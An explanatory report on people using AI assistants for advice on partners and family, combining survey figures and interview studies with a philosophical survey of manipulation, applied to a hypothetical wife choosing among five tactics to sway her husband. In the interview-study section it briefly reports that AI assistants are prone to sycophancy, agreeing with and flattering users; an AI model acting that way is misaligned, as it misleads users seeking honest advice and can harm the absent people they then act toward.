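# When AI relationship coaching becomes manipulation of partners and family

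## How people use AI to decide what to say to partners and family

AI relationship coaching means using a chatbot or coaching app to work out what to say to a partner, parent, child or friend. Most of it probably happens in general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, though some companies sell apps for the purpose. *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* (Khawaja, 2026) names Mojo and Amanda.ai. People ask about minor things, such as whether a text is too blunt, and about problems that may affect whether a marriage lasts.

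AI relationship coaching involves four parties. The user asks for help. The assistant is the chatbot or app that gives the advice or writes the message. The developer is the company that trained the assistant and decided how it should handle such requests, without knowing anything about the particular family. The third party is the partner, relative or friend who will receive the user's words. Third parties are usually outside the chat, have no say in what the user tells the assistant about them, and often do not know the conversation took place.

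People have always asked each other how to handle a difficult husband. But a friend who gives such advice often knows the husband too and may have to face him later, while an AI assistant has only what the user typed to go on. The moral question is when this help becomes manipulation, which for now can loosely mean influence that is neither honest persuasion nor outright force. If it does, the user, the assistant or the developer is doing the manipulating, and someone is wronged by it. Any answer depends on what people ask assistants for.

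### Three kinds of help

The smallest request is for help with the grammar or tone of a message the user has already written. Users also ask for drafts, giving the assistant the gist and having it write the text. Those who want help planning a strategy may not ask for any text. They may describe a situation, ask what the other person is thinking and whether, when and in what spirit to raise the matter, and then find the words themselves.

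*Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), a TIME article, gathers examples from clinicians and researchers of how people use chatbots in their relationships. People ask them to draft apologies and break-up texts and to answer passive-aggressive relatives. They paste in a boyfriend's message and ask what it really means, rehearse a hard conversation, or ask afterwards whether they handled it well. Jimmie Manning, a professor of communication studies at the University of Nevada, described to Haupt a more combative habit among young people, who use chatbots to produce "receipts". For example, a teenager pastes in a text from her mother, asks whether her parents are unreasonably strict, and then shows them the answer as proof.

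Communication researchers distinguish AI-mediated communication, in which an AI system writes, changes or extends messages between people, from AI-guided communication, in which the AI suggests a strategy and the user chooses the words. *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) takes the first term from Hancock and colleagues and the second from Meng and colleagues. It identifies three features of AI-guided communication: the human and the AI both take an active part; the AI contributes strategy, such as how to open a conversation or deal with a conflict, but not the content of the message; and the human decides when to consult the AI and what to do with its advice. The paper's example is someone who asks, after an argument, whether to apologise or stand firm.

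The distinction between correcting a message and changing its strategy is less clear in practice than in theory. Asking for a gentler version of an angry text is a request for correction, but if the assistant removes the complaint altogether, it also changes the strategy.

The share of a message that an AI wrote is a poor guide to how far the AI has shaped what happens to the third party. A ghostwritten thank-you note has very little effect on the aunt who gets it, whereas a user could spend weeks following an AI's plan for wearing down a sister's resistance while speaking to her entirely in their own words. Popular advice still tends to judge AI use by how much of the text the AI wrote. In ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), the dating coach Erika Ettin would limit AI to proofreading. Logan Ury, who directs relationship science at the dating app Hinge,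 says AI should be a "wingman" and not a "ghostwriter", so she accepts feedback and ideas for a date but not pasted messages. Such advice is sensible if the worry is that a match will meet a different person from the one in the messages.

### How many people ask

Two general polls of American adults in 2026 asked about similar uses of AI, but neither published figure isolates relationship advice. The lower figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which reports that 10% of US adults said in February that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that the share was higher among younger adults, at 20% of people aged 18 to 29, 13% of the next age group, and 2% of those 65 and over.

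In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens in early April, a quarter of respondents said they had used AI to "get advice on a personal matter". The share was 36% among people under 45 and 8% among those 65 and over. Half of all respondents said they had not done it and would not consider it.

Much of the gap between 10% and 25% must come from the wording. A personal matter can be a job offer or a rash and not involve a relationship at all. Pew's phrase could instead miss relevant cases, since a man who wants help with a text to his brother may not think of it as emotional support.

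Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey that YouGov carried out in May. It covers what Elon calls AI companion users, who make up 27% of American adults who use the internet. The label is a little misleading, because it includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment. Within this group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters "like relationships, friendships or life choices", 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships, and 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. In the written answers, one respondent had asked how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. Another uses ChatGPT to discuss arguments with a boyfriend about how often to have sex, which the respondent had never told friends about.

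People often agree with a statement without feeling strongly about it, so the 53% may include a lot of weak support. The tables to *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 18% agreed strongly and 35% somewhat. Agreement was 63% among those under 45 and 32% among those 45 and older.

Multiplying these figures gives the share of all adult internet users who use AI for each purpose: about 10% for personal advice, 8% for talking over relationship problems and 14% for difficult situations with other people. A reasonable guess, then, is that one American adult in ten consults an AI about their relationships. The true number is perhaps somewhat higher, and it is certainly much higher among the young. The estimate is rough because it combines answers to questions that meant slightly different things.

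Records of actual use give a smaller number than surveys because they count conversations, not people. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. According to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, 12% of those concerned relationships, or about 4,500 conversations and 0.7% of the filtered sample. This is compatible with the survey figures, since a person who asks Claude about her husband twice a year and about spreadsheets every day counts fully in a survey but hardly shows up in a sample of conversations. Anthropic also looked for questions such as "Should I…?", so its count would probably leave out a request that only asks Claude to reword a message to a sister.

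Polls from the dating business give much higher figures. Axios' *Singles want AI help, not AI partners* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 by Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge. Roughly 64% said that AI helps with building a profile, making conversation and planning dates, though saying this doesn't mean they had used it themselves. Nearly half of the respondents viewed AI in romantic relationships negatively.

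There is very little evidence on how often people want each of the three kinds of help. YouGov asked people who write with AI what they use it for, and 51% said generating ideas, 45% said rewording particular sentences, and 14% said writing entire documents or messages that they send without editing. But these figures cover all kinds of writing, including office email.

### What 26 users told Wan and Hwang

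Between June and August 2025, Wan and Hwang interviewed 26 people who had asked an AI how to communicate with someone. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, they asked each person for examples of when this had worked and when it had not, and how the AI's advice compared with advice from friends and family.

The participants were glad to let the AI write messages at work or to a tutor, where the aim was to be polite and avoid mistakes. With partners, friends and parents, they mostly wanted its ideas and disliked its wording, which they found artificial. Jack, a 24-year-old host, said he could have found the words himself and that the AI gave him "a perspective I hadn't considered before". Participants tended to ask first for an analysis of what had happened, what the other person might be feeling and what they themselves had missed, and only then for a strategy or a rehearsal. If these participants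 are typical, AI-guided communication is the usual form of help in close relationships, and it begins with the AI's interpretation of someone it has never dealt with.

People in the study turned to AI partly because it spared them the awkwardness of asking someone else. Jimmy, a car technician, felt embarrassed when he asked other people for help, as if he then owed them a favour. Leon had noticed friends becoming impatient when he repeated himself. Many said they tried AI only after running out of other options. Most also complained that friends and family just took their side. Kelly's female friends would always conclude that the man was no good. Carina, at 19 the youngest woman in the study, wanted an objective answer and believed that only AI could give her one. Objectivity is the weakest of these reasons, because AI assistants are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter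 the user.

Users described concrete benefits. Coco lost all her money to a scam while living away from home, and her parents' reaction sounded to her like blame. The AI suggested that they were worried. She later explained her feelings to them, they were understanding, and she has told them more about her life since. Richard, who is blind, wanted to go to his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused, and he thought they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared for his safety in a crowd and thought the grief would overwhelm him. He says this made him readier to talk and brought him closer to his family. Others said that using the AI helped them calm down before they answered, or that they learned a method from it. Maggie noticed that the AI shows empathy first and makes its suggestions last, and she now does the same with people.

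These are users' own accounts of their relationships, and nobody interviewed Richard's parents. About half of the participants thought AI had done little or nothing for their relationships, but most of them planned to keep using it for comfort or for help with the next conversation. The other half said it had brought real improvement and tended to use it less over time, some because they had learned what they needed and others because they were wary of relying on it.

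Dependence was the main worry. Coco also wondered whether the articulate person in her conversations was really her, and whether people would accept her without the help. Someone else pointed out that if everybody takes the same advice, everybody will handle a quarrel in the same way. A few suspected that the AI's taste for smoothing things over leaves deeper problems where they were. When Wan and Hwang asked how they would feel if somebody used AI to communicate with them, most took it as a sign of effort. Kelly had found out that her mother was consulting an AI about how to talk to her, and almost cried. Phoebe, on the other hand, would see it as a shortcut. (Whether the other person ought to know is a separate matter.)

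None of the reported worries is about having steered someone unfairly. This does not show that the participants never did so or never thought about it, because the interview questions, which Wan and Hwang print in full, do not cover the subject.

The sample is also small and narrow. All 26 participants were between 19 and 30, 16 were women, and 21 were Chinese. Wan and Hwang recruited them through social media posts and referrals from other participants, and people who had tried AI advice and hated it had little reason to volunteer. They report that the Chinese participants mostly brought conflicts to the AI while the others more often wanted ideas for pleasing a partner, but this comparison is weak evidence because the second group had only five people. Since no participant was over 30, the study also provides little evidence about couples who have been married for decades. Wan and Hwang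 note that they spoke only to people who sought the advice, and never to those on the receiving end.

Two other studies also describe both benefits and possible harms. For *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) collected 90 prompts from 25 people who use AI for advice on sex, dating and relationships, and held 17 interviews. They think such tools might make human relationships healthier but might also worsen loneliness and abuse. In *GenAI As A Romantic Relationship Advisor*, Schaetzle and Buxmann (2026) found that people used AI to reflect and to prepare for therapy, but they also found confirmation bias and dependency. They recommend safeguards that encourage users to talk to their partner.

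### Ana, Ben and five approaches

Suppose Ana wants her mother to move in with her and her husband Ben, who has twice said no. She asks an AI assistant how she can get him to agree. Her request is not unusual. In a survey by Elon University (2026), 31% of AI companion users had used a chatbot to explore major family issues, such as whether to have children or where to live.

The assistant could offer her any of five approaches.

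- A: Ana tells Ben why she wants her mother to live with them, and asks what worries him about it.
- B: She says the same things more gently, and picks a time when he is rested.
- C: She stirs his guilt about neglecting his dying father.
- D: She tells him that her brother has refused to help their mother, which is false.
- E: She reminds him every night, and is cold to him until he agrees.

Ana has the same goal and typed the same question in all five, but the kind of help can vary. The assistant could write A or D out in full as a message for her to send, or it could give her the idea and leave the words to her. E is a routine and a manner with hardly any wording, so Ana could keep it up for a month without saying one sentence that an AI had composed. C needs a fact about Ben's past that only Ana could have given the assistant. The assistant also gets only her version of his two refusals,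 with whatever reasons she remembers him giving. Ben will not know that she asked unless she tells him.

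## What manipulation is and when it is wrong between people who are close

Ana has five ways of getting Ben to agree. Whether any of them is manipulation depends on what the word means, and philosophers have not settled that. Shlomo Cohen warns in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) that people who use "manipulation" and "deception" in different senses risk arguing past each other.

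The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) is a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle, who revised it in March 2026. He starts with examples of what people ordinarily call manipulation. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another, and his reasons have not persuaded her. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, or let her see that he will sulk if she refuses. He might also gaslight her, making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. A good definition would explain what these have in common. Noggle separately asks why manipulation is wrong, since someone can agree that Irving manipulated Tonya and still think he was right to do it.

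### How manipulation differs from persuasion, coercion and lying

Persuasion, as philosophers contrast it with manipulation, means giving someone reasons and letting them decide. Coercion means threatening someone with something so bad that they have no reasonable choice. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say incentives are coercive when they are so strong that no one could fairly expect a rational person to resist them. If Ana threatened to burn the house down unless Ben agreed, that would be coercion. Her coldness in approach E isn't coercion because, though it is unpleasant, he can put up with it for a while.

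The definition of manipulation as "influence that is neither honest persuasion nor outright force" is too broad, because a lot of influence fits that description without being manipulative. Someone who dresses up for a first date tries to make an impression that one evening's clothes hardly justify, and few people would object. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks another person to imagine being on the receiving end, which often works through feeling more than argument.

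Lying is easier to define than manipulation. A liar asserts something he does not believe so that someone else will believe it. Some philosophers count lying as a kind of manipulation, while others treat it as a separate but related act. On either view, a person can manipulate someone without lying. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely through hints and leading questions.

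### Hidden influence and trickery

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) hold that "manipulation is hidden influence". They mean influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily notice by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Iago is a good example, because his scheme would fail if Othello saw it.

The main counterexample comes from family life. Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) takes it from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Barnhill and Klenk both call this manipulation even though Mike hides nothing, and most people probably would too.

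Klenk also objects more generally to the idea that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose a car salesman flatters a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. On this view, the salesman has not manipulated anyone, but only because the buyer was alert. Klenk thinks this misplaces responsibility, since it suggests that a victim who misses the trick has failed to prevent the manipulation. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence could avoid this problem, but Susser and his colleagues reject that definition. Others have proposed that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden. That still excludes a teenager who manipulates a parent by nagging for a new phone, because the teenager's intention is obvious.

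Defining manipulation as hidden influence works especially poorly for families, because people who have lived together for twenty years know each other's tactics very well and the tactics often work anyway.

The trickery account replaces secrecy with the idea of leading someone astray. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulating someone to adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. In their ideal settings, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and make things stand out in proportion to their importance. A person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone else's levers away from the settings that the *manipulator* considers ideal for that person.

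In one of Noggle's examples, a couple, Jack and Jill, are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack brings up her job because she is easier to bully when anxious. He says nothing false, but he makes an irrelevant worry seem important to the decision, and the trickery account explains well what is wrong with that. In related accounts, Claudia Mills says that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones, and Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the target's interest.

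Because the standard is the manipulator's own, the same words can be manipulation from one speaker and not from another. If a friend describes starving children to make you as sad as she thinks you ought to be, she is not manipulating you on this account, even though she is trying to change your feelings. Hansel, who sulks to get his choice of restaurant although he knows it is Gretel's turn, is manipulating her. Awkwardly, a man who sulks because he honestly believes his wishes matter more than other people's is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this result and compares the man, whose fault is selfishness, to someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat and so is wrong but not lying.

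That is hard to accept in a marriage, where most people who sulk think they are in the right. Werner (2024) objects that an account centred on the influencer cannot ignore whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid. Jason Hanna would use an objective standard instead, but then someone has to decide how guilty Ben ought to feel about his father, and it is not obvious who could. Under Noggle's version, Ana can at least examine her own intentions to find out whether she is manipulating Ben.

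His account explains threats less well. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Mark wants her to eat and has made it very hard for her to refuse, but he does not seem to be trying to give her a false belief or an unfitting emotion.

### Pressure and mistakes

The pressure account, which defines manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, fits cases like Mark's well. In their 1986 book on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient whose doctor lets him know that the doctor will be upset if he does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward and might damage his relationship with the doctor. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced him. The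 account easily covers nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail.

The pressure account does not cover Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello to believe anything. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure therefore claim only that it is *enough* for manipulation, and allow that there are other kinds. The account also risks counting too much as manipulation. Ana might tell Ben truthfully that she will be miserable if her mother goes into a home. This makes it harder for him to refuse, but he should know how she would feel. The account needs to distinguish a bad consequence that Ana reports from one that she imposes to get her way.

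Manipulation can be defined as trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something close to this in 1978, defining it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition fits most examples, but it does not explain why people use one word for two such different things.

In his 2025 book, Noggle explains manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. He calls this the mistake account. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure produces *akrasia*, which is acting against one's own better judgement. If Tonya still thinks she should refuse Irving but gives in just to stop the nagging, her mistake is *akrasia*.

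Noggle's theory is weakest in its claim that giving in to pressure is always a mistake. After three weeks of Ana's coldness, Ben could sensibly decide that having his mother-in-law in the spare room is better than more of it. He would then be following his better judgement, yet it would be strange to say that Ana had not manipulated him just because her pressure gave him a good enough reason to give in. Noggle's own review of the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this part will convince people and cites Cohen's doubts.

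### Indifference, and doing without a definition

Klenk thinks philosophers should ask what manipulators fail to care about, rather than asking, as they have, what manipulators intend to do to their targets. He holds that a person acts manipulatively if and only if she aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to them whatever reasons they may have for doing so. A rough test is whether she would have used the method even if it had shown them no reasons at all.

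Klenk first called this kind of influence careless. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, drops the word "careless" because it suggested laziness, whereas manipulators often plan with great care. They are indifferent only to whether the target sees reasons. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares them to bullshitters in Harry Frankfurt's sense, who, unlike liars trying to hide the truth, do not care whether what they say is true.

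The example that best supports the indifference account is a politician who gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment. She does not care about the environment, and would use any other method that won more votes. The voters end up with true beliefs held for good reasons, so she isn't tricking them, and she puts no pressure on them. Klenk still thinks she is manipulating them. People will disagree about this case more than about Iago's. Someone could reply that her motives are poor but that the voters have nothing to complain about.

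The usual objection to Klenk's account is that it is too broad. When a man hugs his wife because she is crying, he wants her to feel better and does not choose the hug for its power to reveal reasons, so by the definition he seems to be manipulating her. Klenk accepts that a lot of influence counts as manipulation, including much of what sellers say to buyers and parents to small children. He replies that "manipulation" should be a neutral word, and that whether a particular case is wrong is a separate question. This is consistent, but it leaves out the accusation of wrongdoing that is part of what people mean when they say a husband is manipulating them. Klenk also admits that he needs to say more about what it takes to reveal a reason to someone.

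In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), Cohen argues that no set of conditions fits every case of manipulation and nothing else, and that cases are instead more or less similar to clear examples. In Cohen's view, we see an influence as manipulation because the metaphor of operating a person like a machine suits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists features that make the metaphor apt, including getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological weaknesses, not being transparent, having effects the target does not want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. None of these is required, and most come in degrees.

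The best support for Cohen's view is that each of the other accounts has failed to handle some familiar tactic. His view sets no strict conditions, so counterexamples are hard to find and objections have to focus on its drawbacks. One is that it cannot give a yes or no answer in borderline cases, which are the ones people argue about. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out a moral consequence as well. If no feature is common to all cases of manipulation, no single reason can count against all of them. Barnhill is less worried about this. She suggests that, for practical purposes, people can often skip the definition, pick out whatever prompted the complaint, and ask whether *that* is objectionable. Couples probably argue this way already, and "You waited until my sister was here" is a more useful accusation than "you are manipulative".

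### Ana's five approaches under each account

None of these philosophers has written about Ana, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | A: explains and asks | B: gentler, when he is rested | C: guilt about his father | D: false story about her brother | E: nightly reminders, coldness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Probably not | Only if he would not easily notice | Yes | No |
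| Trickery (Noggle 1996) | No | No, unless she hopes he will overlook the drawbacks | Yes, if she thinks the guilt is undeserved or beside the point | Yes | Yes, if she wants her wish to count for more than she thinks it should |
| Pressure | No | No | Probably | Outside its scope | Yes |
| Mistake (Noggle 2025) | No | Probably not | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced or overrides his judgement | Yes | Yes, if he gives in against his better judgement |
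| Indifference (Klenk) | No, if she wants him to see her reasons | Depends on why she chose the tone and the time | Yes, if she chose guilt only because it works | Yes | Yes |
| Resemblance to clear cases (Cohen) | Hardly any | Slight | Strong | Strong | Fairly strong |

D is the easy case because no account implies that it is acceptable. The pressure account does not apply to D, but only because it was never meant to cover deception. It would not excuse Ana if her brother, unknown to her, really had decided to refuse, because she would still have tried to deceive Ben. Klenk makes a similar point about Othello, who could fairly complain of manipulation even if his wife had been unfaithful.

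People disagree about C because the answer depends largely on what Ana believes and on what happened to Ben's father. Suppose Ben has often said he regrets not taking his father in. If Ana sincerely thinks he will regret this refusal too, his guilt is relevant, and she is reminding him of something he would want to consider. But if she thinks he did all he could for his father, and mentions the deathbed because it always softens him, C is manipulation on the trickery and indifference accounts. Her sincerity matters less on the pressure account, since refusing has become painful for Ben either way.

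E is plainly manipulation on the pressure account, but not for Susser and his colleagues. The pressure account is more convincing here. Being cold to someone until he agrees is one of the first examples people think of when asked about manipulation within couples, and a definition that leaves it out is of little use to them.

Speaking gently to a rested man usually helps him think, so B often improves the conversation by everybody's standards. But B is also hard to judge, because Ana could choose the same words and the same Saturday morning either because Ben takes things in better then or because he finds it harder to say no when he is in a good mood. He would hear the same thing in both cases. This difference in motive matters much only under the trickery and indifference accounts. Under Klenk's, it matters even for A. If Ana explains her reasons honestly but would just as happily have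 used any trick that worked, her honest explanation counts as manipulation, which many people will find too strict.

### Why manipulation is wrong

Almost no philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya had hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving could find out where by playing on her feelings, most people would want him to do it. The common view is that there is a presumption against manipulation, which can give way for two reasons. Sometimes the manipulation isn't wrong at all, as with misdirection in a game. Sometimes it remains objectionable but is justified by something more important. Marcia Baron defends a view that combines the two. Misleading your wife about her surprise party is harmless fun, whereas making up a story to get the car keys from your drunk brother is justified but regrettable, because it would have been better if he had handed them over when you asked.

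Harm is the most obvious reason manipulation is wrong, but it isn't the only one. Manipulation usually benefits the manipulator and harms the other person, and in a relationship it can lead to subordination and abuse. But people also object to manipulation that does them good. If Ben comes to enjoy living with Ana's mother, he may still be angry when he learns that the story about the brother was false.

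A second explanation is that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the ability to run one's life by one's own decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with a case. Tonya has decided, freely and for good reasons, to leave an abusive partner. When she is tempted to go back, Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, but it would have been better if he had found an honest way to do it. If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, it is unclear why an honest way would be better. A defender can reply that Irving interferes with her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run, which explains both judgments. That reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong to override a person's choices now for the sake of her choices later.

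Other philosophers start from Kant's idea that we must not treat people merely as means. Mills writes that for a manipulator reasons are "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it moves the target. In the most careful version of this approach, Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulation turns a person's ability to act for reasons against them and makes it serve the manipulator, rather than bypassing it. This describes D well. When Ben hears that the brother has refused, he reasons that there is nobody else and that a decent man would help. There is nothing wrong with his reasoning, and Ana is relying on it.

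One objection is that someone who manipulates a person for his own good seems to serve his ends. Renzo answers that she is still imposing an end, that he should get what he wants, and is not leaving it to him whether and how to pursue it. Cohen (2025) raises a broader objection in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, rejecting the claim that manipulation necessarily shows disrespect. The standard for respect could also be set too high. If respect for Ben allowed only unemotional argument, Ana could not even let him see how worried she is about her mother.

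Noggle (2025) argues that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This explanation is simple, but people who discover that a partner has manipulated them tend to feel violated, and a mistake alone does not usually make people feel that way.

Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, and that its being manipulation adds no further wrong. A great advantage of this view is that we don't have to agree on a definition of manipulation first. It works for D if Ben has a right that his wife not lie to him. But we would need to find a right in every clear case, and to have independent reason to believe in it. This is harder for E, because Ben has no general right to a warm welcome every evening. Perhaps he has a claim that Ana not ration her affection to win an argument, but if so, he has it because they are married and have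 some understanding about how to treat each other, and he could not make the same claim against a colleague.

### Love, tact and the terms of a relationship

Most theories of manipulation were designed to explain cases involving doctors, advertisers and villains in plays. Close relationships raise a particular difficulty, because some manipulation may be part of what makes them work.

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive one another has little to do with autonomy. Her first reason is that manipulators need their targets to keep the ability to choose, because they want them to choose a certain thing. Her second is that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulative influence, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often grows out of behaviour that one could fairly call manipulative. People who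 are courting hide their worst habits, pretend to be busier than they are, and arrange to run into each other by accident.

A defender of autonomy can reply to both steps. A person with false information still makes a choice, but he is less able to get what he is after. Ben may want to live quietly and also to do right by Ana's family, and D prevents him from finding out how far these aims conflict. A good account of autonomy should include that ability. As for courtship, the defender can agree that people would consent to much of it, and conclude that those manipulations are not wrongful.

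Martin and Strudler discuss a darker case of seduction, one that Buss herself uses. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and their future, then abandons her. Eric Cave, in *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, argues on grounds of autonomy that some seduction is presumptively immoral even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperation.

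Buss's argument is best read as a warning against explaining everything by autonomy. She still recognizes that we are sometimes obliged not to manipulate each other. The example of falling in love also doesn't carry over easily to a marriage. Someone who enjoys a little strategy at the start of a romance may strongly object to the same methods when they are used to influence who will live in his house for the next ten years.

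Cohen's defence of manipulation is about everyday life more than romance. He holds that manipulation is often bad but not bad in itself, and that it has an important role as a "lubricant" of social frictions. His examples are mild, such as using non-rational means to calm somebody's insecurities so that an evening goes well. Because social life needs so much of this, he finds it implausible that manipulation is bad at its core, and even denies that it is typically bad.

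Noggle argues that ordinary speakers use the word "manipulation" as a criticism. One can stretch it to cover tact, but one still has to explain what is wrong with the bad cases. That seems right as far as it goes. Jongepier and Klenk similarly note that sulking to get your way and comforting a friend might both count as manipulative, though only the sulking is bad. A husband who steers the dinner conversation away from his wife's failed exam is doing nothing wrong, whether or not one calls it manipulation.

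Noggle and Cohen disagree about more than definitions, though. Noggle believes that renouncing manipulation is a precondition of genuine friendship, and of any relationship built on trust, respect and a wish to promote the other's interests. He thinks that friends and lovers implicitly agree not to manipulate each other, while strangers do not. If so, manipulation is worse between people who are close. The narrower definition removes part of the conflict with Cohen, because a woman who reassures a friend she thinks is too hard on himself is not leading him astray. It does not resolve the conflict over kind white lies. Praising a partner's dreadful novel is manipulation by Noggle's definition, but couples would differ over whether it is a betrayal or an act of love.

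This difference between couples is a reason to take Patricia Greenspan's theory seriously. She argued in 2003 that the trouble with manipulation is that it sets up unfair terms of social exchange, and she compared it to price-fixing. People constantly adjust to one another's moods and opinions, and they give friends and partners some control over how they see their own options. A manipulator takes more than a fair share of that control. This also betrays people's trust, which they extend on the assumption that the other person will not exploit it.

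Greenspan's approach can justify some manipulation as well as complaints about it. If a friend is depressed and wants to dwell on his troubles, you may cheer him up by drawing his attention to what is going well, because looking after him in this way is part of being his friend. Telling him what you are doing might ruin the effect. She also tolerates hinting, steering a conversation, and presenting your own wish as a shared one, provided that the other person can easily recognise and resist these moves. Even then, too much delicate handling is insulting, because it implies that the person could not cope with a straightforward request.

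Such permission has limits. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens safely, and the crew uses the opportunity to mutiny. Ulysses agreed to be restrained, but he didn't agree to a mutiny. Similarly, Ben may be happy for Ana to manage his moods when he comes home from a bad day without having agreed to let her manage his opinion of her mother.

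Several of the tactics Greenspan describes are common at home. One person cries or shows off in a way that obliges the other to be supportive, because holding back would look like a cruel rebuff. These tactics work by exploiting good qualities such as sympathy, politeness and a sense of responsibility. C works the same way, since it would have no effect on a man who did not care about his father.

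She also explains what is unfair about manipulation that everyone can see. Her example is a boss who describes each unpleasant task as a favour, because he could have assigned something worse, and expects employees to treat him as a benefactor. They are not fooled, but they cannot object because they cannot say what is going on. E can work in the same way. If Ben asks Ana what is wrong and she says "nothing", he knows why she is being cold but has no way to discuss it. If she says that she will stay angry until he takes her mother's situation seriously, she is still pressuring him, perhaps too much, but he can reply that this is unfair.

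Greenspan considers a simpler test from Annette Baier's work on trust, under which trust is appropriate if it would survive learning what the other person is relying on. The test gives sensible results for Ana. Ben would probably not mind hearing that she waited until he had slept, but he would mind very much about D. Greenspan thinks passing the test is not enough, though. Her counterexample is a professor whose colleagues put her in charge of a tenure committee because of her reputation for high standards, so that they need not be seen criticising the candidate. The professor knows what they are doing, is proud of her standards, and even agrees with them about the candidate, but she can still resent their using her as a puppet.

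The theory's weakness is that the terms of a relationship are rarely clear. Couples do not write them down, each partner may remember them differently, and a long habit of one person giving way can look like an agreement. An assistant that has heard only from Ana is even less able to tell what the terms are. Even so, Greenspan's theory suits couples and families better than its rivals do. It explains why the same teasing remark is fine in one marriage and hurtful in another, and it fills a gap in Gibert's view by suggesting where Ben's claim against E could come from. It also gives manipulators who are unmoved by talk of rational autonomy a reason to care, because they still need the other person's trust and can lose it.

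### When the weaker partner manipulates

If manipulation is wrong because it is unfair, it may be excusable when the situation was unfair to begin with. Greenspan calls this compensatory manipulation. She notes that writers have often recommended manipulation to women, at least where women cannot act openly to get what they want. Employees do something similar when they let a boss believe a good idea was his own. Children may manipulate because they often have no other way to get anything. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that manipulation by prisoners can be a normal response to being locked up.

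Suppose a woman's husband controls the money and will not discuss it, so she gets him to pay for a course by letting him think it was his idea. His complaint that she treated him unfairly is weak, because he set unfair terms himself. Ben's complaint against Ana might be weak for the same reason if he owned the house and had refused twice without giving a reason or letting her explain. That would excuse some indirectness, but it would do less to excuse D, because she might still have an honest alternative, such as asking her brother to speak to Ben.

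The excuse is easy to abuse. Greenspan also writes of "the tyranny of the weak", in which someone provokes another person, who must then either put up with it or respond in a way that looks aggressive. People are also poor judges of who is weaker. In a long quarrel both partners may sincerely feel powerless, Ana because Ben can simply keep saying no, and Ben because he faces his wife and her mother together. If feeling powerless were enough, nearly everyone would be allowed to manipulate. A fair version of the excuse would require that the person really cannot get a hearing by speaking openly, and that the manipulation only makes up for this.

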